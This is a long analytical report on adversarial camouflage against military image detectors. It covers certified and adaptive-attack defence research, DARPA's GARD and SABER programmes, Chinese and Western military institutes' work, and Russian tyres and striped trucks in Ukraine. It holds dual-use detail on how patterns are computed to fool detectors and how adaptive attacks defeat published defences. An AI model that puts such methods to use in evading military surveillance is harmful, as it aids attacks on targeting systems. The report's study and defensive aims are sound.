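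Recent work has improved certified defences mainly for classifiers. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) builds on PatchCleanser, an older method that covers parts of the image in turn. PatchCleanser had certified almost nothing on traffic signs because the networks misread signs that were partly covered. Training the networks on masked images raised the share of signs guaranteed to be read correctly, despite a patch covering 2.4 percent of the image, from 1.7 to 53.5 percent on one network and from 4.8 to 60.0 percent on another. Accuracy on images without a patch fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each image takes 666 runs of the network. These are the largest certified gains among the recent results, but a road sign that fills the picture is a much easier object than a distant vehicle.

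For a system with a human operator, it may be enough to guarantee an alarm when a patch causes an error, rather than a correct answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, certify that their method, HiCert, will raise an alarm at any harmful patched version of an image. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, HiCert can certify an image even if the classifier gets it wrong without a patch. *MRCert* (2026) is aimed at certifying images that already contain a patch when the system receives them. ObjectSeeker's certificates, by contrast, come from test images with known answers, so an operator looking at a new picture can't tell whether the guarantee applies to the vehicles in it.

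Certified defences can also do worse than uncertified ones against a real attack. Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with one patch, which lowered its average precision to 32 percent. ObjectSeeker, which is certified, raised this to 69 percent, and NutNet, which is not, raised it to 87 percent. But NutNet's score is for one attack that had not been designed to get past it, while ObjectSeeker's proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

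### Several scales, frames and sensors

The desert trial suggested a defence that needs no knowledge of the pattern. Patches stopped working when they became small in the image, so the searching side can shrink the image. If a drone with the small camera described earlier photographs a car from 30 metres, a two-metre decal is 47 pixels wide. Shrinking the picture to a quarter of its width leaves the decal 12 pixels wide and the car 27 pixels long, much as they would look from 120 metres. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a separate model for each scale and combining their answers. If the models disagree, a person should look at the picture.

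The researchers infer from the desert footage that a patch is extremely unlikely to succeed at every scale. But an attacker who knew about the defence could compute a pattern against all the models at once, using large blocks of colour that remain visible when the image is shrunk. Such a pattern would probably be weaker at each scale. The defence requires extra computing and models that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels.

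Tracking objects over time relies on the fact that a patch seldom works in every frame. Zhang and colleagues illustrate right and wrong ways to track with a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the car's software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of her movements, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision.

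There was no attacker in that case, but an adversarial patch that made a truck flicker between "truck", "building" and nothing would exploit the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a list of objects in the area and matches each new detection to one of them, regardless of its label. This helps against patterns that fool the detector only intermittently, but does nothing against camouflage that works continuously from the drone's angle.

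Combining sensors is the most promising of these measures, since a printed pattern doesn't affect radar. Thermal cameras offer less certain protection. Van Lier and colleagues' visible-light pattern hardly affected an infrared detector, but *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes earlier work in which clothing made with aerogel, an insulating material, fooled thermal detectors even on moving people. To fool a system with both visible-light and thermal cameras, a single garment or cover would have to work against both.

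The way a system combines its sensors matters as much as their number. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss a vehicle 10 percent of the time, independently of each other. If the system reports a vehicle when at least two of them detect it, it misses

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of vehicles. Now suppose a pattern blinds the camera completely. The other two sensors must both succeed, which happens 81 percent of the time, so the system misses 19 percent of vehicles. The radar alone would have missed only 10 percent. A system that accepts a report from any one sensor would miss just 1 percent, but it would also pass on every sensor's false alarms.

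Zhang and colleagues likewise warn against simple majority votes, because sensors can fail together, as two of the three did in the Uber accident. A situation that is unusual for one sensor may be unusual for the others. The researchers prefer to combine the readings in a shared record of objects over time.

### Thirteen broken defences

Most of these defences look good when their designers test them against existing attacks. But an enemy who learns about a defence can account for it when computing the pattern, which researchers call an adaptive attack. For instance, if the defence detects rough texture, the attacker adds a penalty for roughness to the loss.

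Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, which had recently appeared at three leading machine-learning conferences. Under attack, most of the defended classifiers did no better than an undefended baseline. The designers of twelve defences confirmed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

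Nearly all of the designers of the thirteen defences had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, but they often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then cause sudden jumps in the output, so an attacker can no longer use the gradient to work out how to alter the image. The attacker can instead try many small changes and watch how the scores respond. Tramèr and colleagues found that the attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and that no single method would have beaten all thirteen defences.

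Some of the defences were worse than nothing when combined with adversarial training, because training against a weak attack taught the network to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues accept that another version of a broken defence might still help. Their study dealt with classifiers and slight changes to whole images, so it is a warning about testing methods rather than a direct measurement of defences against patches.

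Later patch defences have a mixed record. When Zheng and colleagues adapted their attacks in 2025, they got past SAC easily and also beat LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD held up well, partly because it relies on a large, complicated segmentation model that is hard to attack with gradient-based methods. DIFFender held up better than NutNet because it has a random element. Zmask and Jedi resisted the attacks because they detect properties a patch needs to work, so suppressing those properties also weakens the patch.

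The defences that resisted best have serious drawbacks. PAD needs half a minute per image, and the average scores of DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi were nearly 20 points below NutNet's. No defence in the comparison combined accuracy, speed and clear resistance to adapted attacks. Certified defences are proven to withstand such attacks, but only for the objects and patch sizes the proof covers.

Tests with adaptive attacks normally assume that the attacker has the defended model. They describe the worst case, because in wartime the hiding side may not know which defence its opponent uses. Capturing a drone with readable software would bring that side much closer to having the model.

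### GARD and its open test tools

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to find defences that work against more than one kind of attack. At its launch, DARPA (2019) observed that existing defences protected against specific attacks defined in advance. The programme also aimed to develop better ways to test machine-learning systems and a theory of why they are vulnerable.

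In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released the GARD programme's test tools to the public. Armory is a virtual test bed in which researchers run known attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme. APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Google contributed a collection of defences known to be broken, so that newcomers could practise finding the faults. Bruce Draper, who led GARD, compared this openness with cryptography, where public attempts to break systems have led to better ones.

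The comparison with cryptography holds for testing methods but less well for defences. Cryptographers who break a cipher can usually recommend another that has survived years of attack, but a team whose patch defence fails has no replacement with such a record.

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. According to ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek said the office could customise them for defence needs, while the open versions would improve defences more broadly.

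DARPA's *GARD* page links to the test bed on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so rival armies can use it too. A foreign laboratory can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own detectors, and to test its camouflage against the published defences before painting any vehicles. It can't download the Pentagon's customised versions or the results of testing them on American weapons.

Later work moved from laboratory benchmarks to military equipment. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) advised the US Air Force to have red teams, groups that play the enemy, look for weaknesses in its AI systems, and then to train the systems against the weaknesses they find and test them again. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER, a 24-month programme to build such a team and try it in a series of exercises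 on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft.

DARPA's *SABER* page says that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". So when SABER began, after five years of GARD, the Pentagon had good tools for comparing defences in the laboratory but little idea how its fielded systems would perform against a real opponent.

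### More attacks than defences

Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field is partly to blame for the shortage of good defences. Zhang found that 16 broad reviews of AI security cited 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. The imbalance was greater in computer vision, where attacks outnumbered defences among the cited papers from the three main conferences by 4.64 to 1 at CVPR, 10 to 1 at ICCV and 17 to 1 at ECCV.

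He says the imbalance exists because an attack paper succeeds if it breaks one model under favourable conditions, while a defence paper has to show that its method survives many attacks, including ones adapted to it, without slowing the system down or making it less accurate. Even then, a later attack can overturn the result. Making a defence work in a real product also takes engineering that universities rarely do, and companies that do it seldom publish the details.

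The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are included. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, while leaving out one on certified defences raises it to 1.92. Youqian Zhang acknowledges that his figures show what reviewers chose to cite, which may differ from what the field produced. The round ratios for ICCV and ECCV also suggest that he found very few defence papers from either conference, perhaps only one. If so, a handful more would change those ratios greatly.

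He raises the best objection to his argument himself, that a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. He answers that researchers have been studying adversarial examples for years, and that the gap should have narrowed as the field grew but widened instead. That answer is fair if attack and defence papers compete for the same effort, but defences are often built from published attacks. Zheng and colleagues needed 13 of them to build the collection that doubled their patch finders' average score on unfamiliar patches. The Fraunhofer group presented its splinter patterns at a military communications conference in May 2026 as possible camouflage, a tool for red teams and a guide to hardening detectors. A count that gives each paper one label would probably list that work as an attack.

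His point about standards is harder to answer. If one success under good conditions is enough to publish an attack, the literature will make attacks look stronger than they are. RAND's team suspected this when it failed to reproduce some attacks. An army that believed the published success rates would expect too much of its camouflage and might spend money protecting its detectors from patterns that don't work in the field.

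## Which armed forces have taken up this research?

Defence researchers in at least six countries have built on the published attacks, and some have probably built on work from a rival's army. There is much less evidence that any force has put a computed pattern into service.

Armed forces can take up an idea to different degrees. Military writers may discuss it, defence institutes may test it, firms may sell it, units may train with it and, in the fullest case, forces may field it. The influence of published papers is easiest to prove for institutes, because their researchers cite the work they build on. It is harder to prove for a unit that puts out a decoy, because the unit cites no sources and armies used nets and decoys long before adversarial patches existed.

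### Discussion in military journals

Chinese military writers worried early on that such attacks would work against their own side. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reviews 58 journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence engineers and academics. These writers expected machine learning to make targets easier to find and strike, but feared that relying on it would leave their systems open to adversarial examples. That fear gives the PLA a reason to use the research to harden its own systems. It also suggests that the writers learned of the weakness from open research, since it became known through published papers. The articles are weaker evidence of what China could do. CSET found that the writers tended to overestimate American military AI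 and described shortages of data, computing power and technically trained personnel at home.

More recent Chinese writing treats the opponent's AI as a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that targets data, algorithms and computing power. Forces attack the data by adding junk or corrupted examples, and by changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Coatings and emitters can imitate a different vehicle, including its engine vibration. Forces attack the algorithms with inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak spots. They attack computing power by striking data centres and communication links, or by flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to overload the computers. *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued that attacking all three at once works best.

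An adversarial patch would fit both of the first two parts, since it changes a vehicle's appearance and exploits a weakness in the model. Most of the doctrine could have developed from camouflage and electronic warfare without help from computer scientists. The clearest sign of their influence is a 2024 study in which PLA researchers listed adversarial attacks, polluted data and hidden backdoors among the available techniques.

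The same writing also covers protection, though it often focuses on the commander. *PLA Daily* warned that officers could become dependent on AI and amplify biases in its training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations so that officers learn when to overrule the AI.

The U.S. Naval Institute published an article arguing for painting warships to fool algorithms. It starts from the dazzle camouflage of the First World War, which made it harder for a submarine captain to judge which way a ship was heading. The modern version would target software that searches satellite and drone images. If a classifier has learned, for instance, that warships are grey and container ships are black, blue or green, a change of colour could fool it. The article also proposes removable structures to alter a ship's outline. Navy engineers would first test designs by running altered photographs through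 their best guess at the Chinese models.

This argument draws on open research, including altered stop signs and the spectacle frames that misled face recognition. But the suggestion that a few well-placed sections of paint might be enough is optimistic. In Norwegian tests by Løkken and colleagues, a pattern that worked on one ship classifier failed on others. Universities had already done much of the work on fooling cameras, but according to the article, no comparable public research existed on fooling radar and electromagnetic classifiers, so defence laboratories would have to do that work themselves.

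### Tests by Chinese military institutes

A PLA team came fifth out of about a hundred in an open contest in 2021. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, in which teams altered photographs so that classifiers mislabelled them but people could still recognise what they showed. The organisers changed the target classifiers partway through, which rewarded methods that transferred from one classifier to another.

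The seven members of the PLA team came from the Army Engineering University. They began with the fast method that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, added three published improvements, and rotated the pictures by up to 30 degrees during the computation. They attacked eight public classifiers at once, four of which already had adversarial training. In the final, their images fooled the target 78 percent of the time.

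CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organisation, pointed out that the PLA could use this experience to defeat an opponent's classifiers or to make its own more robust. The contest shows that PLA researchers use the open literature, but it is weak evidence that they work on camouflage, because the team altered image files and did not have to print anything.

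*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to something an army could paint on a vehicle. Seven of its eight authors worked at the Defense Innovation Institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science. They computed a pattern for the whole car except the glass, tyres and lights, rather than a flat patch like the one by Thys and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues built their method largely from publicly available work. The penalty for the detector's object score followed Thys and colleagues, the smoothness term came from research on spectacle frames, and the 12,500 training pictures came from an earlier camouflage study. They computed the pattern on YOLOv3 and tested it in simulation on four other detectors, where it lowered the rate of correct detection from 82 to 92 percent for the plain car to between 29 and 34 percent. They also promised to release their code, which would let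 others borrow from their work in turn.

They wrote that they chose cars because vehicle surveillance is common in daily life. The military purpose is therefore an inference from where they worked, though a fairly safe one. The academy's later paper, *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, addressed how easily people notice such patterns, a problem that would matter to soldiers.

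Chinese army universities have also tested physical objects. *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author worked at the Army Military Transportation University, reports a one-piece pattern designed to work from every angle. The pattern fooled classifiers about 66 percent of the time on 3D-printed models. In a black-box test against Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, it produced the specific wrong label the researchers wanted in 42 percent of cases. *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (Di, Cai and colleagues), from the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, tested a real vehicle covered in such a pattern.

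### Tests by the United States and its allies

The experiments by the Adhikari, van Lier and Løkken teams also belong at this stage, since they came from Dutch and Norwegian defence research.

Australian research on hiding aircraft shows how easily people trying to evade detection can use a tool made for defenders. Wise and Plested, at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, built their patch with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library that the GARD programme's test bed also uses. They adapted an attack already in the library to make the patch less visible. The final computation took about 20 hours on one data-centre graphics card. On their five photographs, the patch lowered the detector's average precision for aircraft from almost 100 percent to 7 percent, while a plain white patch lowered it to 69 percent. They then put their code online. Results on five photographs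 are weak evidence about real aircraft, but one student and a supervisor used a public library to produce a candidate camouflage without any secret information.

The US Army Research Laboratory has supported work on patterns that a unit could apply in practice. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) objected that most published patterns would need expensive printers and trained installers. They restricted theirs to blocks about 15 centimetres wide on the roof and five colours taken from the surrounding landscape, and they left clear any windows the driver needs to see through. They also tried changing the vehicle's shape.

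The table shows how many vehicles the detectors originally found but then missed, minus any they newly detected. The researchers computed the designs in one simulator and tested them in a more realistic one.

| Change to the vehicle | First simulator | More realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern with no restrictions | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Computed blocks in five set colours, windows left clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
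| Random blocks in five set colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Computed shape, ordinary paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |

The practical version of the pattern was much weaker. It did better in the second simulator than in the one used to compute it, but the random blocks did too, so part of that improvement did not come from the computed design. Changing the vehicle's shape worked well in both simulators, but the change had to be large, which would make the vehicle costly to modify and awkward to drive. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues mention military camouflage as a use for such attacks and say their main subject is the resilience of detectors. They released the code and data.

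Belgium's Royal Military Academy has a project devoted entirely to the problem, *AI – Resistant Camouflage*. The project's page shows a photograph from April 2022, when the armed forces presented their new camouflage clothing. The academy ran the detector YOLOv5 on the photograph, and it detected the soldiers and the defence minister with about the same confidence. A photograph from a presentation is a poor test of clothing meant to blend into terrain, but the academy evidently used it to argue for funding. The project has 0.4 million euros from the defence research fund for 2023 to 2027. The researchers plan to look for weaknesses in the detectors that armies use or soon will, print patterns that exploit those weaknesses, and test the prints outdoors in different light. Later stages cover moving targets, which software can recognise by the way they walk or fly, and thermal cameras.

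German researchers have probably built on PLA work. In *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage for counter-AI reconnaissance*, Hübner and Schwegmann (2023) set out to deceive both people and software. They tried to extend Dual Attribute Adversarial Camouflage, a method Wang and others proposed in 2021, to work against more than one network. The published version of that method has six authors, four of whom share a surname and initial with members of the PLA team in the 2021 contest, including Yunfei Zheng. The matching names do not confirm an affiliation, but four matches in the same narrow field are unlikely to be a coincidence.

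*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, the Fraunhofer paper on splinter patterns, cites the same method. It also discusses a 2022 camouflage for whole vehicles, whose authors' names again overlap with those of Duan and colleagues at the Chinese army universities. The German group says that camouflage looks suspicious and tries to avoid this by using established military colours. It also suggests extending its method to Flecktarn, the German army's spotted pattern. If the names do belong to the same people, researchers in a NATO country have tried to fix a weakness in a method that Chinese army researchers published.

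### What firms sell

Chinese firms sell equipment that could deceive a detector. Defense One lists Huaqin Technology, which markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visible-light sensors, and Yangzhou Spark, which offers nets, suits, coatings and devices that imitate a vehicle's signature. JX Gauss advertises full-sized inflatable radar vehicles with remotely controlled moving parts. These products suit the counter-AI doctrine, but their link to adversarial research is only inferred. There is no reference in the product descriptions to a pattern computed against a detector. A net hides a vehicle by covering it and matching the background, and a good inflatable radar fools people as well as software.

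The connection is much firmer for RealAI's RealSafe, which automatically generates inputs meant to fool a model and checks how well the model withstands them. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper on the 2021 contest listed RealAI as an affiliation, so the firm had people in open attack research before PLA interest in the contest drew attention abroad. RealSafe is sold for hardening models, though a Defense One article argues that such tools also teach their users how to attack. The article groups RealSafe with products from Tencent Cloud and Qi'anxin, but those mainly protect language models from malicious prompts, tainted data and leaks, and have little to do with vision systems.

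The PLA buys AI from commercial firms. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. This strengthens the Naval Institute's case for hiding ships, and Probasco and colleagues recommend that the US government invest in deception and in countering Chinese sensors. The requests don't show that the PLA bought RealSafe or any other product on Defense One's list.

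Western firms have discussed adversarial camouflage more openly as an idea than as a product. Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* (2026) says that the printed pattern on a mass-produced net repeats, and that detection software could learn to recognise the repetition. More variation would help, but that remedy does not come from adversarial research. The Swedish arms maker also describes nets with computed patterns that might make a detector mistake a covered tank for a tree, though it announces no such net. Its expert is Schwegmann, the co-author of the German study, who expects adversarial camouflage to supplement the ordinary kind because its effects are "sometimes quite fragile in the real world". Saab is therefore still only discussing the idea, which reached camouflage designers through the same research that probably began with a PLA team.

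*3D Adversarial Camouflage*, by a former researcher at a firm called Advai, describes a vehicle pattern developed there that looks military and fools detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN. He says it achieved the highest success rate yet recorded for a physical 3D attack, but a non-disclosure agreement covers how the team made and tested it, so nobody outside can compare that result with the published ones. He names no customer. The project clearly grew out of open research, since he traces it to the work of Szegedy and colleagues, but the team's findings have not gone back into the literature.

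That secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of public evidence. An army that intends to use a working pattern has every reason to keep it secret, whereas a university gains from publishing it. This must partly explain why there is less public evidence of fielding than of testing. However, armies may also keep disappointing trials secret, so the lack of evidence does not prove that they have succeeded in secret.

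### Exercises, and the missing evidence of fielding

Chinese units have trained to deceive AI with decoys. In an exercise at the Zhurihe range in the Gobi Desert, according to Defense One, the Red commander filled the range with dummy guns and false unit signatures. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed its fire at the dummies, and the strike appeared to destroy Red's artillery. But the firing revealed where Blue's guns were, and Blue had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

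The account comes from the winning side and doesn't separate the AI's mistakes from its users' mistakes. The plan didn't require a computed pattern. A commander in 1944 would have understood it, and it might have fooled a human observer too.

On the searching side, a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills in August 2023 so that pilots had to tell them apart. This serves the same purpose as hardening a detector, but it trains the pilot instead. Defense One recommends that American forces include real and fake targets in every major exercise and give the units that play the enemy their own deception equipment. The SABER programme, which plans to attack autonomous vehicles and aircraft during exercises, is more directly linked to the published research than either of the Chinese examples.

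There is little published evidence that the Russian or Ukrainian armed forces have taken up this research. SecurityLab summarised the Chinese CephCam system for Russian readers the day after the paper came out, which shows how quickly news of a paper can spread but not that a Russian institute tried to copy the system. Kot's paper from Kyiv Polytechnic, on drone reconnaissance, is about finding targets rather than hiding them. Neither is evidence of a military programme on adversarial patterns. Armies at war may learn more from field trials than from writing papers, and the unusual paint on some Russian vehicles could be an example, whether or not anyone computed the pattern.

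## What has the war in Ukraine shown about paint, detectors and the speed of adaptation?

In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on its bombers, and in 2026 it began painting supply trucks in stripes. Russia probably meant both measures to confuse software that recognises targets. They are the closest thing to a public wartime trial of the ideas in the research, although neither appears to have used a computed pattern.

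### Tyres on bombers

Satellite pictures from August 2023 showed tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. Later pictures showed tyres on other aircraft, and by October 2024 the Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024).

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles, though some observers thought they were there to absorb blast. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles and had begun using a land-attack version of its own Neptune. These missiles reportedly take infrared pictures near the end of their flight and compare them with stored images. Rubber warms and cools differently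 from metal, so tyres could break up the outline of a wing in infrared. In an earlier article, The War Zone had called the effect unknown.

The best-known support for this explanation came from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. At a CSIS panel on 13 September 2024, she said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings (*AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, transcript, 2024). The War Zone treated this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but in her example Moore didn't mention Russia, a missile or a test. Because her command was using and testing detectors, her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse them, but it is weaker evidence about missile seekers, which may match images without using a neural network.

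On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases, including Olenya, with 117 small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that the drones hit more than 40 aircraft. According to The Insider, the aircraft had little protection apart from the tyres. People flew the drones using live video sent over Russian mobile networks, and they could still recognise a bomber covered in tyres.

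CSIS thinks that recognition software, probably trained on retired bombers in a Ukrainian museum, helped the pilots aim at weak points such as fuel tanks. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone chose its own aim point. The raid therefore showed that tyres don't stop a human pilot, but not whether they would have stopped a missile.

### Stripes on trucks

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One type it used was the Hornet, a polystyrene aircraft made in the United States at a reported cost of $6,000. According to RFE/RL, an operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. One person could in principle oversee several Hornets at once.

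Photographs of oddly painted Russian trucks began to circulate in late May. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on KAMAZ and Ural trucks, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and the other of leaf-like swirls. Both covered the wheels and tyres. This was sensible, even if the painters didn't know why, because bare tyres had helped the detector find the car from ground level in Liang and colleagues' simulations. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) told Russian readers that the paint was meant to counter the Hornet's optics.

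Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that the painted patterns would certainly affect a detector that had no examples of them in its training data. He added that armies want detectors to generalise cautiously, so that one trained on military buses doesn't report school buses. That caution also makes a detector easier to fool with paint. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thought the stripes might work better than many people realised, but that any one design wouldn't work for long.

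One of the Russian bloggers who had publicised the trucks expected the stripes to have no effect on modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. The trade outlet Defense Express objected that dazzle paint had been designed for a different problem. According to Khomenko's summary of the argument in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, naval dazzle made it hard for people to judge a ship's speed, heading and distance, and target-recognition software doesn't rely on those measurements. This is a fair criticism of the historical comparison, but stripes could still disrupt the colours and textures that a detector uses.

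Ukrainian officials revealed little. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, saying the paint would not stop his unit from burning the trucks. He would have had good reason to say so even if the paint were causing trouble. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian body that promotes military inventions, told RFE/RL that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to give details.

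Later figures on truck losses don't show whether the stripes protected trucks. Euromaidan Press' *Russia bet 50 vehicles that the drones would miss* cites the mapper Clément Molin, who used official strike videos to count 600 Russian trucks damaged or destroyed in June and 240 in the first week of July, a rise from 20 a day to 34. The stripes clearly didn't stop the campaign. But Ukraine was also flying more drones, and the published totals don't separate striped trucks from plain ones, so the paint could have saved some trucks even as total losses rose.

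A useful test would compare the share of trucks on the road that have stripes with the share among trucks that were hit. If 10 percent of trucks on the road had stripes but only 5 percent of those hit did, a striped truck's risk of being hit would be 47 percent of a plain one's. The result could still mislead if striped trucks used safer roads.

Russian units soon tried other measures. Khomenko's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* reports that in early June observers in Crimea saw a military Ural repainted as a civilian dump truck. The driver wore civilian clothes, but the truck had military number plates. Euromaidan Press reports that by July some trucks had anti-drone cages, gun teams were guarding important convoys, and more convoys were using back roads. These measures show at least that Russian commanders didn't think stripes were enough.

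The dump-truck disguise makes a military truck look like something the detector has learned to ignore, whereas stripes make it look unlike anything in the training data. The disguise may also fool the operator, which stripes can't do, but it puts the drivers of real dump trucks in greater danger.

### Unfamiliar paint and computed paint

Humphreys said the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the images used to train the detector. An adversarial pattern usually does this too, but its designers have also computed it to lower a detector's confidence.

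Suppose a pattern has 10,000 points, each either light or dark. One choice raises the detector's score for "truck" by 0.0001 and the other lowers it by the same amount, but which is which varies from point to point. An attacker with the gradient knows the right choice everywhere and can lower the score by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$$

A painter who chooses at random gets some points right and others wrong, so most of the effects cancel. The typical change is

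$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$$

and it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

Unlike random dots, real stripes are large and have strong contrast, so they can disrupt a whole outline at once and could have a far greater effect than this calculation suggests. But the painter can't know how large the effect is, or even whether it makes detection harder or easier, without testing the pattern on a detector. In the Fraunhofer group's tests, computed splinter patterns hid people from the detector far better than random ones in the same colours.

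Detectors can still find a vehicle that looks unfamiliar. Those in RAND's desert trial usually found the unpatched Jeep, although none of them had a class for Jeeps.

Stripes have a clear advantage over most computed patterns because they remain visible from further away. At 120 metres, the camera in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation would blur away the detail of a computed decal, but a painted stripe 30 centimetres wide would still cover nearly two pixels. Stripes also need no printer and no information about the opponent's detector.

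There is no good evidence that either Russian measure came from published research. The tyres fit an older problem, missiles that find their targets by matching images. The press traced the stripes to the naval dazzle paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917. The patterns also look improvised. A computed pattern depends on its exact shapes and colours, but the Russian trucks had at least two quite different designs, apparently in white paint over whatever colour was underneath.

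Someone may have tried the stripes on a public detector first, since that would be quick and leave no public trace. The researchers may also have influenced the stripes indirectly. Their altered road signs and printed patches made it widely known that strange patterns can fool neural networks, and a Russian officer could have picked up the idea without reading a paper.

### How fast each side can adapt

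Zhang and colleagues use the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making, to describe how the searching side responds. The table sets their timescales, which are rough estimates, beside what is publicly known about the striped trucks.

| Step | RAND's estimate | The striped trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable | Photographs were public within days of the first reports |
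| Develop a fix | Days to weeks | Not public |
| Send out new software | Hours | Not public |
| Train people | Weeks | Probably little needed, since people recognise the trucks |

Noticing the failure is usually the hardest step, because a vehicle that the detector misses leaves nothing on the screen. Zhang and colleagues suggest spot checks and statistical alerts, such as a warning when detections on a busy road suddenly fall. In this case, Russian bloggers made the paint much easier to notice by posting pictures of the trucks. Subtler paint might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

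The next step is to collect examples for retraining. Humphreys estimated that a detector would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, but not all of them have to be photographs. Engineers could put stripes on a 3D model of a KAMAZ and render it from many angles, using the same graphics tools that researchers use to compute attacks. They could also vary the stripes at random, so that the detector learns to recognise a truck under many kinds of paint. Zheng and colleagues' experiments give some support for this, since retraining on many kinds of patch also improved defences against unfamiliar patches.

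The retrained detector then needs testing to make sure it still finds plain trucks and doesn't report civilian ones. RAND's estimate of hours applies only after that testing. Attack drones are fairly easy to update, since most fly only once and crews can load the new model before launch.

There is little public evidence of how quickly Ukraine updates its models. On the CSIS panel, Gregory Allen cited his colleague Kateryna Bondar's view that Russian tactics change every week and that models must change as often to keep up. That is an expert's judgement of what is needed, and neither of them said how often Ukraine manages this.

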